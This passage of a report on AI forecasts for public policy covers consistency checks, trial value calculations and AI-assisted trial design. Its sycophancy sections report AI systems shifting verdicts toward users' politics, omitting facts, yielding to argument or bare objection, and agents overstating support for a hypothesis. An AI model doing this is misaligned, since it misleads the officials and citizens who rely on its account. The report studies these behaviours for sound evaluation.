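An even simpler check is to ask the same question in different ways. In the UNESCO report, five models averaged 88.6% correct in English and 78.3% in Swahili. If the questions were the same, the models must, on average, have answered at least 10.3% of them correctly in English and incorrectly in Swahili. A user who knew no climate science could have found many of these contradictions by comparing translated answers. The researchers' objections also tested consistency, since "I don't think that's right" contains no information about the climate and shouldn't change the answer.

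Newer models may pass the easiest checks. De Neufville writes that AI forecasting systems can now follow the rule that probabilities add up to 100%, but still sometimes apply probability incorrectly.

Some checks look logical but depend on an assumption about the world. One plausible assumption is that a payment of $1,000 a month would reduce working hours more than one of $500, but the larger payment might let some people fix a car or pay for childcare and so work more. A model that predicts a smaller reduction for the larger payment could be wrong, but its predictions aren't inconsistent.

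Consistency checks miss any error that affects all the answers in a compatible way. Ana, the invented forecaster who doubled every effect, would pass the evening course check. Her estimates would be +$2,000 and −$3,000 for the two groups and +$500 for the average, which are consistent with each other. Asking her again in Swahili wouldn't help if she doubled the effects in that language too. GPT-4o made this kind of stable mistake in Chen and colleagues' test.

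Developers could also train a model to make its answers agree without making them more accurate. The easiest way to be consistent is to predict that no policy affects anyone. That prediction passes the evening course check but is wrong about both groups.

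## How people ask for and use the advice

In Vivalt's test, the models read a registered plan and answered neutrally worded questions. A commissioner is more likely to type "I've always thought handouts make people lazy. Does guaranteed income actually work?", object to part of the reply, and then decide what to tell the board. A model that forecasts well from a plan could still give this commissioner a distorted account of the evidence.

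For example, the model could tell an opponent of cash programs that recipients work five hours less a week, when the trial found 1.3. It could give the right number but leave out the short-lived reduction in stress. Or it could report all the findings accurately and change only its verdict on whether the program is worth the money. Comparing the reply with the trial would expose the wrong number and the omission, but no trial can show whether the verdict is right. Most experiments on how models respond to users' politics have measured verdicts.

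### When the user reveals a political view

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) covered questions of both fact and value. In 7,500 conversations with six AI systems, a scripted user chatted about a topic, revealed a randomly assigned view of it, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models scored the replies from 0 to 10. On climate change, 10 meant that warming is serious and caused by humans; on abortion, it meant that abortion should be legal in all cases.

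| System | Climate: replies to strong skeptics | Climate: replies to users who strongly accept the evidence | Abortion: range of averages across users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.98 | 10.00 | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.97 | 10.00 | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 9.97 | 10.00 | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 6.78 | 8.35 | 0.07 to 4.05 |

GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and Mistral described climate change in nearly the same way to everyone, but their answers on abortion moved toward the user's view. A model that adapts its answers on questions of value to the user therefore doesn't necessarily do so on questions of fact. The abortion averages cover only replies that took a position, and every system in the table except GPT-5.5 declined to take one at least three-quarters of the time.

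Grok changed its account of climate science when replying to skeptics. Most of those replies accepted that humans cause warming but played down how serious it is, and about a quarter took the skeptic's side outright. Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed its climate answers, but on abortion it took a position in 35% of its replies to strongly conservative users and in about 3% of its replies to everyone else.

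Climate change is an easy test because the scientific consensus is well known. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on policy questions with evidence on both sides. They gave the models short invented news items and asked for a brief opinion on each. One item reported that investment in renewable energy projects rose by 22% after stricter air quality rules, while factories' compliance costs rose by 12%. Some prompts also included a political profile of the user, an opinion in the user's own words, or both. A panel of three language models then checked the replies for bias.

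| What the prompt revealed about the user | Replies that left out one side's facts or arguments | Replies that treated one position as the only defensible one |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% | 18% |
| Political profile | 20% | 30% |
| Opinion | 28% | 38% |
| Both | 39% | 49% |

Checking the facts in a reply won't reveal that it is one-sided, because every sentence can still be true. An opponent of guaranteed income might read only about the lost working hours, and a supporter only about the reduced stress. But the models were writing opinions of at most 200 words, and they might leave out less if asked for a full summary of the evidence. Also, none of the 13 models was a flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

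Users can't fully avoid this by keeping their opinions to themselves. The models that responded most to a political profile tended to respond least to a stated opinion. Kimi K2.5 moved away from the user's stated opinion but strongly toward the views it associated with the user's profile. A chatbot may already have such a profile. In a small test, *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found that ChatGPT tailored its answers to political views it had inferred from custom instructions and saved memories, even when the questions were about other topics.

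### Loaded wording

A commissioner who states no opinion may still reveal one by writing "handouts" instead of "guaranteed income". *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The choice of terms moved the models' answers toward the side that uses them by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale of support.

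Changing the terms made the seven open-weight models switch the side they supported in 16.9% of pairs, and the three closed models in 4.2%. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs on multiple-choice questions, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each did so in at most 0.9%.

Building an assumption into the question had a larger effect, 1.14 points on average. This is weaker evidence of yielding, because the two versions of the question made different claims. Someone can consistently agree both that immigration strains public services and that it helps the economy grow.

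Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also varied the description of the user. Among the models they could test, answers to liberal and conservative users differed least for Claude Haiku 5.5 (0.61 points) and most for Qwen 3.6 27B (1.48 points). The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference.

These scores measure support for a position, so they don't show whether the models also changed their predictions of a policy's effects. A county could check this by asking for the expected change in weekly working hours in two separate conversations, one about "handouts" and one about "guaranteed income". If the two answers differ by more than repeated answers to the same wording do, the wording has affected the forecast.

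### Slant in the model itself

A model could also favor one side regardless of who asks. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, had 20 models predict the direction of effects reported in leading economics and finance journals. They identified 1,056 effects on which supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results. For example, supporters of free markets would expect a higher minimum wage to reduce hiring, while supporters of intervention would expect employment not to fall.

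The models did worse on these contested effects. The closed models were right on 60.8% of them and 74.5% of the rest. Of the 20 models, 17 were also more accurate when the published result fit the pro-intervention view. On average, they were right on 70.3% of those results and 59.8% of the results that fit the free-market view.

A forecaster with no slant could produce this gap, which Lee and colleagues interpret as ideological bias. The comparison covered 507 results that fit the pro-intervention view and 371 that fit the free-market view. Each model made about 300 mistakes on average. A forecaster that made 150 mistakes on each kind of result would be right on 70.4% of the first and 59.6% of the second, almost exactly the models' averages.

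The direction of the wrong answers is a better sign of slant. For the closed models, wrong answers that fit the pro-intervention view outnumbered those that fit the free-market view by only 2.3% of all errors. The gap was 7.3% for the open-weight models and 16.9% for one small model, Qwen 3-8B. The average slant was small, but a county that uses a cheap model may have one that is not close to the average.

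### Arguments and objections

Models give in more when users argue their case. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese, including whether Brazil's cash transfer program is effective. Another language model played the user for five turns, once supporting the claim and once opposing it. In some conversations it kept asking for the tested model's opinion, and in others it only argued its side.

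The median model sided with both the supporter and the opponent on 50% of topics when the user asked for an opinion, and on 79% when the user argued. The models mostly defended established science when asked for an opinion, but some yielded on vaccines, climate change and evolution when the user argued. If a model tells supporters that a cash program works and tells opponents that it doesn't, it has misinformed at least one group.

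The 79% may overstate how often models changed their conclusions, because a language model checked only the final reply for concessions, and a reply can concede a good argument without accepting the whole case. Models also differed in how often they yielded. Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with both users on only 8% of topics when the users argued, compared with 87% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Even an objection with no argument can change a model's answer, as UNESCO's researchers found with climate questions. But it can also lead the model to correct a mistake. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) measures both effects using multiple-choice questions and challenges that contain no new information. If a is the share of first answers that are right, c the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and k the share of right answers that it abandons, then:

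change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

Objecting to a model's answers raises accuracy if the share of first answers that are right is below c ÷ (c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers the model corrects and k is the share of right answers it abandons. Suppose a model corrects 30% of its wrong answers and abandons 10% of its right ones. The threshold is then 75%. If 60% of its first answers are right, objecting raises accuracy by 6 percentage points, but if 90% are right, objecting lowers it by 6 points. So asking "Are you sure?" can help with hard questions but do harm with easy ones.

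This calculation assumes that the user challenges every answer. If a commissioner challenges only unwelcome answers, welcome answers that are wrong will go uncorrected. The final answers will then tend to match the commissioner's views, even if the model considers each objection fairly.

### Same numbers, different conclusion

A county might also ask an AI agent to analyze the county's data. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told two coding agents to find support for a hypothesis. The agents' estimates hardly changed, but one agent almost always wrote that the data supported the hypothesis. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) similarly reports that, across three datasets and four models, agents with a persona that wanted to confirm the hypothesis supported it more often than agents with a skeptical persona. The summary of an analysis could therefore mislead a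 commissioner who reads nothing else, even if the estimates are sound.

The way a chatbot frames accurate information can also affect what people decide. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people used a chatbot while deciding whether to change US defense spending. Some of the chatbots gave similar content to a neutral one but framed it around particular values. Their users made significantly different budget choices from the neutral chatbot's users. Some people whose values clashed with the framing became more attached to their original choice.

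Polite wording can also obscure a correction. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that, in five languages, models often mixed their corrections of false claims with agreement and indirect phrasing. The phrasing of a correction was related to how well it changed people's beliefs. For example, if a reply begins "You're right to worry about work incentives" and corrects a false claim only in its third paragraph, a commissioner may still believe the claim after reading it.

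People may also seek out an adviser who shares their politics. When participants in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) could choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking bot, 88.8% of liberals and 64.2% of conservatives chose the one that matched their politics.

### Forecasting with an AI assistant

People may not make full use of a model's forecasts, even when the forecasts are good. In *Can large language models help predict results* (2024), Lippert, Dreber and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict 24 effects from a then-unpublished study of how people judge men and women who express anger at work. The average of 50 GPT-4 forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the average forecast of 119 researchers. The correlation for the older GPT-3.5 was only 0.07.

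These were 24 related effects from one study. The high correlations came mostly from differences between the six traits participants rated, such as warmth and dominance. GPT-4 and the researchers could predict that anger would affect some ratings more than others, which is easier than predicting how its effects differ between men and women.

In a second experiment, 223 people from a university's pool of study participants forecast the same effects, then revised their forecasts using either a GPT-4 chatbot or web search. With the chatbot, the median squared error fell from 0.27 to 0.23. With web search, it fell from 0.30 to 0.28, though that drop could be due to chance. The two improvements did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that the chatbot helped more than web search.

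A typical single GPT-4 forecast had a squared error of 0.09, so most people would have done much better by copying one. They may not have asked for numbers, or may have trusted their own guesses too much. A county that buys access to an accurate model therefore can't assume its staff will forecast as accurately as the model does.

People can also benefit from an adviser that gives bad advice. In *AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025), 991 people answered six forecasting questions with an AI assistant. One assistant had instructions based on the methods of superforecasters. Another had instructions to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events had happened. The control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

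Both assistants made people 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group. One question greatly influenced this result. Without it, the improvement was 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the deliberately flawed one. The researchers calculated these figures after seeing the data, so the difference between the assistants is uncertain. The flawed assistant may still have supplied useful facts or prompted people to think harder. The control group also used a weaker model, which may explain part of the benefit.

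Bad advice can still improve an estimate. Suppose a program's true effect is 0.10 SD, a commissioner guesses 0.50, and an AI system says 0.25, which is two and a half times too high. If the commissioner moves halfway to the AI's figure, the new estimate is 0.375, and the error falls from 0.40 to 0.275. An analyst who started at 0.12 and also moved halfway would end up at 0.185, and the error would rise from 0.02 to 0.085. A gain in average accuracy therefore depends on who was in the experiment as well as on the quality of the advice.

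### Checking published studies with AI

Help from AI can also make experts less thorough. Brodeur and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams that checked published social science. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some let ChatGPT do most of the work. The teams tried to reproduce each published result from the original study's data, looked for coding errors, and proposed further checks.

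The human-only teams reproduced 94% of results and the AI-assisted teams 91%, too small a difference to matter. But the human-only teams found significantly more major coding errors. A team can reproduce a number exactly without noticing that a mistake in the code produced it. The experiment doesn't show why the AI-assisted teams missed more errors, but they may have read less of the code themselves.

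The AI-led teams reproduced only 37% of results, found fewer errors of every kind, and took longer. Brodeur and colleagues say this figure probably understates what AI can do. In a later test by Holtdirk and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7, working on its own, reached the original conclusion in most studies. Better models may close the gap in reproduction, but they could also make people even less inclined to check the code.

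### What officials report about using AI

UK officials have started using AI to find evidence for policy. In *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Kanders, 2026), the British innovation charity Nesta describes pilots of Policy Atlas, its tool for finding and summarizing policy research. So far, 40 people at the Department of Health and Social Care have used it, along with 10 at the Cabinet Office and others elsewhere in government. Nesta collected usage data and Microsoft Teams messages, and conducted short interviews.

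Users mostly valued the tool for getting a quick overview and learning what other countries had tried. A research officer at the health department said it had saved a great deal of time on an urgent request, but that understanding and weighing the evidence took as long as before. Former officials wanted findings they could put straight into a briefing. That would save more time but also make it easier to skip weighing the evidence. Kanders says the tool doesn't replace an analyst or a full evidence review.

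Nesta built the tool, and people who liked it may have been more willing to be interviewed. Even complete usage data from a neutral evaluator could show only that an official opened six studies in ten minutes, not whether the official understood them, whether the tool missed a seventh that contradicted them, or what the department would have decided without the tool. If officials choose a different policy after using the tool, the new policy could be better or worse.

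Researchers can also analyze the conversations themselves. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy, a tendency to tell people what they want to hear, in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. It reported finding sycophancy in 9% of these conversations and in 25% of those about relationships (quoted in Willison, 2026). A similar analysis of policy conversations could show how often a model's answers are sycophantic, but not whether anyone acted on them or whether the decision turned out well.

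Surveys have the same limit. Ashokkumar and colleagues asked 460 social scientists how they would probably use AI predictions of experiments and what risks they saw. The answers can help researchers decide which uses to test, but they only show what scientists expect, and people often misjudge whether a tool makes them more accurate.

A department could learn more by giving the tool to a random half of its officials and asking everyone to forecast the same unpublished trials. It could also have experts grade the officials' briefings without knowing who had used the tool. With 50 officials, the standard error of the difference between the two groups would be about 0.28 standard deviations (SD), so only a very large effect could be distinguished from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.20 SD, the department would need nearly 800 officials, or fewer if each completed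 several tasks.

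## When to act on an AI forecast without a trial

A county with an AI forecast but no trial can adopt the program, reject it, or pay for a trial first. The right choice depends on how likely the forecast is to lead to the wrong decision and how bad that mistake would be.

### A program that might not pay for itself

Suppose a county is considering a mentoring program that costs $1,000 per person. Its officials value an improvement of 0.01 standard deviations (SD) at $100 per person, so the program breaks even at 0.10 SD. An AI system reads the plan for a trial with 1,000 people and forecasts an improvement of 0.15 SD, with an 80% predictive interval from 0.02 to 0.28. The forecast is 0.05 SD above break-even, so the expected net gain is $500 per person. If the county had to decide today and cared only about the average effect, it should adopt the program.

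To estimate the chance that this is a mistake, we can assume that the possible effects follow a normal distribution. About 80% of a normal distribution lies within 1.28 standard deviations of the mean. The interval extends 0.13 on each side of the forecast, so the standard deviation is 0.13 ÷ 1.28, or about 0.102. Break-even is 0.05 below the forecast, which is 0.49 standard deviations, so the chance that the effect falls below break-even is about 31%.

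Learning the true effect first would help only in that 31% of cases, because the county would then drop the program. The average shortfall in those cases is about 0.065 SD, so the knowledge is worth 0.31 × 0.065, or about 0.02 SD per person ($200). In general:

value of knowing the true effect = spread × (h − d × p)

Here d is the distance from the forecast to break-even, measured in spreads (0.49), h is the height of the standard normal curve at d (0.353), and p is the chance of falling short of break-even (0.31).

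This calculation overstates the county's doubt, because the interval also allows for a trial's sampling error, while the county needs to know only the true effect. If the two sources of uncertainty are independent, their variances add up, so the county can subtract one:

variance of the true effect = variance of the reported result − squared standard error

A trial of 1,000 people, half of them in the comparison group, has a standard error of about 0.063 SD. Subtracting its square (0.0040) from the square of the spread (0.0103) leaves 0.0063, so the corrected spread is 0.079 SD. The chance of falling short drops from 31% to 26%, and the value of knowing the true effect drops from $200 to about $130 per person. The correction removes 39% of the variance, which is realistic because sampling error made up about the same share of GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error in the 19 papers for which Vivalt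 could measure it.

The county may have to increase its uncertainty again, because its own program could work better or worse than the one in the trial. If the two effects typically differ by 0.08 SD, the chance of falling short rises to 33%. The county could also ask the model for an interval for the true effect in its own program, but Vivalt tested calibration only for intervals for reported results.

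### What a trial would be worth

No trial reveals the true effect exactly, so a trial is worth less than perfect knowledge. The table uses the spread of 0.079 and assumes the county combines the trial's result with the forecast, giving more weight to the more precise of the two.

| What the county learns first | Value per person served later |
|---|---|
| Result of a trial with 400 people | $40 |
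| Result of a trial with 1,000 people | $74 |
| Result of a trial with 4,000 people | $109 |
| The exact true effect | $127 |

With 1,000 people in the trial, its result gets 61% of the weight and the forecast 39%. The combined estimate then falls below break-even only if the trial's estimate is below about 0.07 SD, which has about a one in five chance. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a meeting of researchers from technology companies and universities, recommends asking what evidence from real users would change a decision. If no plausible result would change the county's decision, the county should not pay for a trial.

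The number of people the program will serve matters most. If the trial of 1,000 adds $300,000 to the cost of the program, it pays for itself only if more than about 4,000 people will later be eligible. The trial's result would be worth $37,000 for a program that serves 500 people and $3.7 million for one that serves 50,000.

Waiting for a trial can also cost more than its result is worth. Suppose the program would serve 2,000 people a year for ten years, and the trial takes two years. Holding the program back would deprive 4,000 people of an expected $500 each, a loss of $2 million. The trial's result would be worth only about $1.2 million to the remaining 16,000. But if more people apply than the program can take, the county can run the trial without delaying anyone by starting now, filling the places by lottery and following the people who lose.

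Starting now is a good idea only if the county can stop later. Laura Gilbert, who worked on data science at 10 Downing Street, describes a costly failure in *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026). In 2014 the UK Ministry of Justice began a £3.7 billion reform without a pilot, handing much of the probation service to 21 private companies. The ministry agreed to pay the companies for reducing reoffending, but the data took two years to arrive and nobody could attribute the results to a particular company. The number of new offenses per reoffender rose by 22%, and ending the contracts early cost £467 million. Results from a pilot would have been most valuable before the ministry signed the contracts.

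Gilbert contrasts this with a 2022 directive that prison staff stop calling prisoners "residents". Gilbert found research on how labels affect people but no study that isolates this word's effect on reoffending. The directive cost almost nothing, and the ministry could have withdrawn it the next day. A forecast and a careful reading of the research would have been enough for a decision like that.

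Possible harm to a minority of participants strengthens the case for a trial. Suppose mentoring helps 90% of participants by 0.20 SD and sets the other 10% back by 0.30 SD. The average is still 0.15 SD, so none of the calculations above would change. But if officials count a loss three times as heavily as an equal gain, the weighted average is 0.09 SD and the program no longer breaks even. Models have a weak record of predicting differences between groups, so a forecast might not reveal the harm.

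An ordinary trial might also miss this harm. A trial of 1,000 people would include only about 100 from the harmed group, and the standard error for that group would be 0.20 SD. The researchers would need about 350 people from the group to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 0.30 SD. A county that suspects such harm should recruit extra people from the group at risk.

A county choosing what to pilot should also look at the top of each interval. The county can drop a pilot that fails, so a small chance of a large benefit counts for more than it would in a permanent program. Vivalt found that picking the top tenth of effects by their 90th percentile instead of their average changed 21% to 40% of the selections, depending on the model. But a 90th percentile may be high only because a small trial produced a wide interval.

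### Arguments about relying on forecasts

Officials sometimes can't get trial evidence, and then the alternative to a good forecast is a less informed personal belief. Vivalt acknowledges that asking only that AI forecasts beat human ones in such cases may look like a step backward, since economists adopted rigorous methods to avoid the biases of guesswork. In *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, Inzlicht applies a similar standard to asylum claims in Canada, where people wait about four years for a decision. Inzlicht argues that critics of automated decisions compare them with an ideal instead of with tired and overloaded officials.

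Governments can make policy so poorly that relying on an AI forecast could easily be better. Gilbert reports having watched, more than once, four men from the same school create a policy overnight in a Downing Street room, over pizza and beer, for an announcement the next morning.

However, a forecast can be better than the alternative without being accurate enough to replace a trial. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) explains the scale used by the forecasting test ForecastBench. Someone who always says 50% scores 50, and someone who is always certain and right scores 100. Superforecasters score 68.9 and the best AI systems score 68.8, so both are closer to 50 than to 100. A county could reasonably trust such a forecast over its own guess and still pay for a trial.

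Bickley objects that predicting how people respond is not the same as understanding them. He cites Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett's warning about "illusions of understanding", in which a useful-looking output leads people to think they understand more than they do. Understanding may not matter much for a single decision to adopt or reject a program, since a calibrated forecast is useful even if nobody knows why the program works. It matters more once the program is running, because if mentoring disappoints, the county needs to know whether the mentors failed to show up or showed up and made no difference. Chou and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the steps through which a program is supposed to work, as well as the final outcome.

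Harford adds that making a forecast can be valuable in itself, because it brings experts and decision makers together to think in a structured way. He cites research by Philip Tetlock and others in which taking part in forecasting tournaments tended to reduce political polarization. An official who only reads the model's number misses these benefits. The county can keep most of them by having officials make and discuss their own forecasts before they see the model's.

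Research could also drift toward topics that models predict well. Bickley thinks simulated answers may be least reliable for new issues, fast-moving events and marginalized communities. If a county tests only the programs that a model predicts will work, it may never learn that the model's forecasts are too low for programs serving these communities. Vivalt recommends concentrating research where AI forecasts are uncertain and a clearer answer could change a policy. This would counter the drift, provided that the model's intervals reflect how wrong its forecasts tend to be, but a narrow interval around a wrong forecast would still lead researchers to pass over that program.

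As a remedy, Chou and colleagues suggest testing a random subset of the ideas that a model rejects. But this takes many tests. If a county tested 20 of these ideas and none worked, up to 14% of all the rejected ideas could still be good. At that rate, a random sample of 20 would include no good ideas about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰).

The most basic objection is about accountability. Margetts (2022), in *Rethinking AI for Good Governance*, points out that allocating public resources and protecting rights involve more value judgments than a company's decisions do. Mulgan (2026), in *Knowledge Twins*, writes that when politicians promise results, citizens expect to be able to examine the reasoning. When they can't, they may protest. According to *Predicting the Future?* (Pignataro, 2026), a report on a talk by Gilbert, the UK's 2020 algorithm for exam grades led to street protests and to criticism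 that the government had not been open about the model's limits or how to appeal.

Officials may need judgment even to choose how to use a model. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes how Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle used language models in four different ways to analyze 63 United Nations texts. They found no technical criterion for choosing among the four, so people have to make that choice and take responsibility for it.

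A numerical forecast can make accountability easier if officials keep it separate from their value judgments. In the mentoring example, the model supplied the forecast of 0.15 SD, and the officials decided that 0.01 SD was worth $100. A voter can challenge either number. Doing so would be harder if the officials had asked the model whether to adopt the program, because its answer would have mixed the forecast with a value judgment.

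A forecast can change the outcome it predicts. In an interview with Lawfare, Carissa Véliz, who wrote a book on prediction, argues that public predictions are often power plays by people with an interest in the outcome. Harford, who quotes Véliz, is uneasy that the most accurate forecasts may come from systems that very powerful companies control. A county could also make a forecast come true by accident, for example by assigning its weakest staff to a program it expects to fail. The county can reduce these risks by comparing models from several companies and by not telling the people who run a program the forecast.

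### Trials that use AI predictions

A county that does run a trial can use AI predictions to get a more precise result from the same number of people. Before the lottery, a model predicts each participant's outcome from what the researchers already know, such as past test scores or an application letter. The researchers then calculate:

estimated effect = (A₁ − A₀) − b × (P₁ − P₀)

A₁ and A₀ are the average actual outcomes in the program group and the comparison group. P₁ and P₀ are the average predictions for the same people, and b is the weight given to the predictions.

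Suppose the mentored students score 6 points higher than the others. The model had predicted a gap of 4 points from the students' earlier records, because the lottery happened to put stronger students in the mentored group. If b is 0.5, the estimated effect is 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 4 points.

The estimate stays unbiased even if the predictions are wrong. The model makes them before the lottery, so only chance decides which group gets the people with high predictions. Across all possible lotteries, P₁ − P₀ therefore averages zero:

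average estimate = true effect − b × 0 = true effect

If the model overpredicts every score by 20 points, P₁ and P₀ both rise by 20 and their difference doesn't change. If the predictions are worthless, P₁ − P₀ is noise that averages zero.

That noise can make the estimate less precise, so the choice of b matters. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) recommends estimating b with ordinary regression. When the predictions are uninformative, regression sets b near zero, so the result is almost the same as without them. Estimating b from the trial's own data introduces a very small bias that disappears as the trial grows.

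They tried this on two experiments, each with 600 people, that tested whether people choose differently when they have to opt out rather than opt in. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 predicted each person's choice from a long profile.

| How the researchers used the predictions | Effect on organ donation | Effect on choosing green energy |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | +4.4 points | +24.7 points |
| With b from regression | +4.4 points, variance 2% lower | +24.7 points, variance 14% lower |
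| With b fixed at 1 | +7.2 points, variance 36% higher | +26.9 points, variance 8% higher |
| In place of each person's unobserved choice | −27.8 points | −19.6 points |

In the last row, the researchers used the model's prediction of what each person would have done in the other group. Random assignment does not protect that calculation from the model's errors, and both estimates had the wrong sign.

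The gains from regression are modest. A 14% reduction in variance makes a sample of 600 people as informative as one of about 695. Hullman and colleagues cite a study in which adding 100,000 AI predictions to 10,000 human decisions was equivalent to adding at most 1,275 more human decisions. They ask whether researchers with enough human data to correct a model would be just as happy with the human data alone.

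Ordinary records can be more useful than a language model. In a test by Arbour and colleagues on an online platform, using data on users' past behavior reduced the variance by 15.5%, and adding AI predictions increased the reduction only to 16.4%. In a trial of job training, participants' past earnings might similarly account for most of the reduction.

AI seems to help more when the information is in text. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2026) reanalyzed a trial of whether free access to scientific papers increases citations. A small OpenAI model compared the papers' abstracts, and in the best case this improved precision as much as adding nearly 50% more papers to the trial would have.

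How researchers ask for the predictions also matters. When Lowe and colleagues asked the model whether each of about 1,000 defendants would reoffend, it predicted that none would, so its answers couldn't be used to tell them apart. They then showed it two defendants at a time, asked which was more likely to reoffend, and used the number of times it picked each defendant as a risk score.

Other researchers are refining the method. In *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?*, Ruan, Ma and colleagues (2025) weight the predictions differently for different kinds of people, since a model may predict some of them better than others. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) offer software that helps researchers divide a budget between collecting human data and generating predictions.

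As with the corrected survey of residents, the reduction in sample size depends on how well the model predicts individual outcomes. If its predictions have a correlation of 0.3 with the actual outcomes, the county could run the mentoring trial with 910 people instead of 1,000.

The guarantee against bias doesn't cover the weighted average of trial and forecast that the county used to value a trial. If the forecast is 0.10 SD too high, giving it 39% of the weight makes the combined estimate about 0.04 SD too high on average. Officials should therefore see the trial's own estimate next to the combined one.

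### A checking procedure for an agency

An agency that regularly uses AI forecasts can learn how reliable they are for its own decisions. To start, it should log each forecast before any result exists, with its interval, the exact question, the plan given to the model, the model's version, the break-even effect and the decision. A fixed, neutral prompt keeps an official's views from influencing the forecast. Officials should log their own forecasts too, since the agency can't otherwise tell whether the model improves on their judgment. Chou and colleagues recommend also recording rejected and abandoned ideas, because a collection of past tests may otherwise contain mostly successes and memorable failures.

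When results arrive, the agency compares the mean squared error of the model's forecasts, the officials' forecasts and a constant forecast of zero in each policy area, because a good overall score could hide poor forecasts in one area, such as housing. In *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025), Luke Hewitt, who co-led the tests of GPT-4 with Ashwini Ashokkumar, says people need to ask whether a new use is close enough to those on which researchers have validated a model, and scores by area help an agency answer that.

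A single area may take years to produce enough results. If a model is well calibrated, five or fewer of ten independent results will fall inside its 80% intervals only 3% of the time, so that would be a clear warning. But a model whose 80% intervals actually contain only 60% of results would trigger the warning just 37% of the time. Agencies with similar programs could detect such problems sooner by sharing their logs.

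The agency can then recalibrate new forecasts by fitting a line to the old ones:

recalibrated forecast = intercept + slope × original forecast

In Vivalt's test, the slope for GPT-6 Astra was 0.86. With that slope and an intercept of zero, the mentoring forecast would fall from 0.15 to about 0.13 SD. The chance of falling short of break-even would rise from 26% to 36%, so even a small correction matters when a forecast is close to break-even. A slope based on ten results is very uncertain, so the agency should pull it toward the slope for all areas combined. It should also widen the intervals if too few results fall inside them.

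This approach requires trustworthy results, so the agency should choose a share of its decisions by lottery and test them in randomized trials. If officials picked which programs to test, they might avoid the ones they had promoted. An agency that approves 15 proposals a year and rejects 25 could randomly draw three approved and two rejected proposals for trials, after removing any that would be illegal or likely to cause serious harm. It could test the approved programs by assigning places by lottery or by introducing each program in different towns in random order.

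A rejected proposal has a smaller chance of selection than an approved one, so the agency has to weight the results:

average error = (15 × average error for approved + 25 × average error for rejected) ÷ 40

If the mean squared error is 0.01 for the approved programs and 0.03 for the rejected ones, the weighted average is about 0.023. A simple average of the five trials would be 0.018, which understates the model's error.

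The agency should also decide in advance what it will do if the model scores badly. For example, it could require a trial for every large program in an area where the model's last 20 forecasts were no better than always predicting zero effect.
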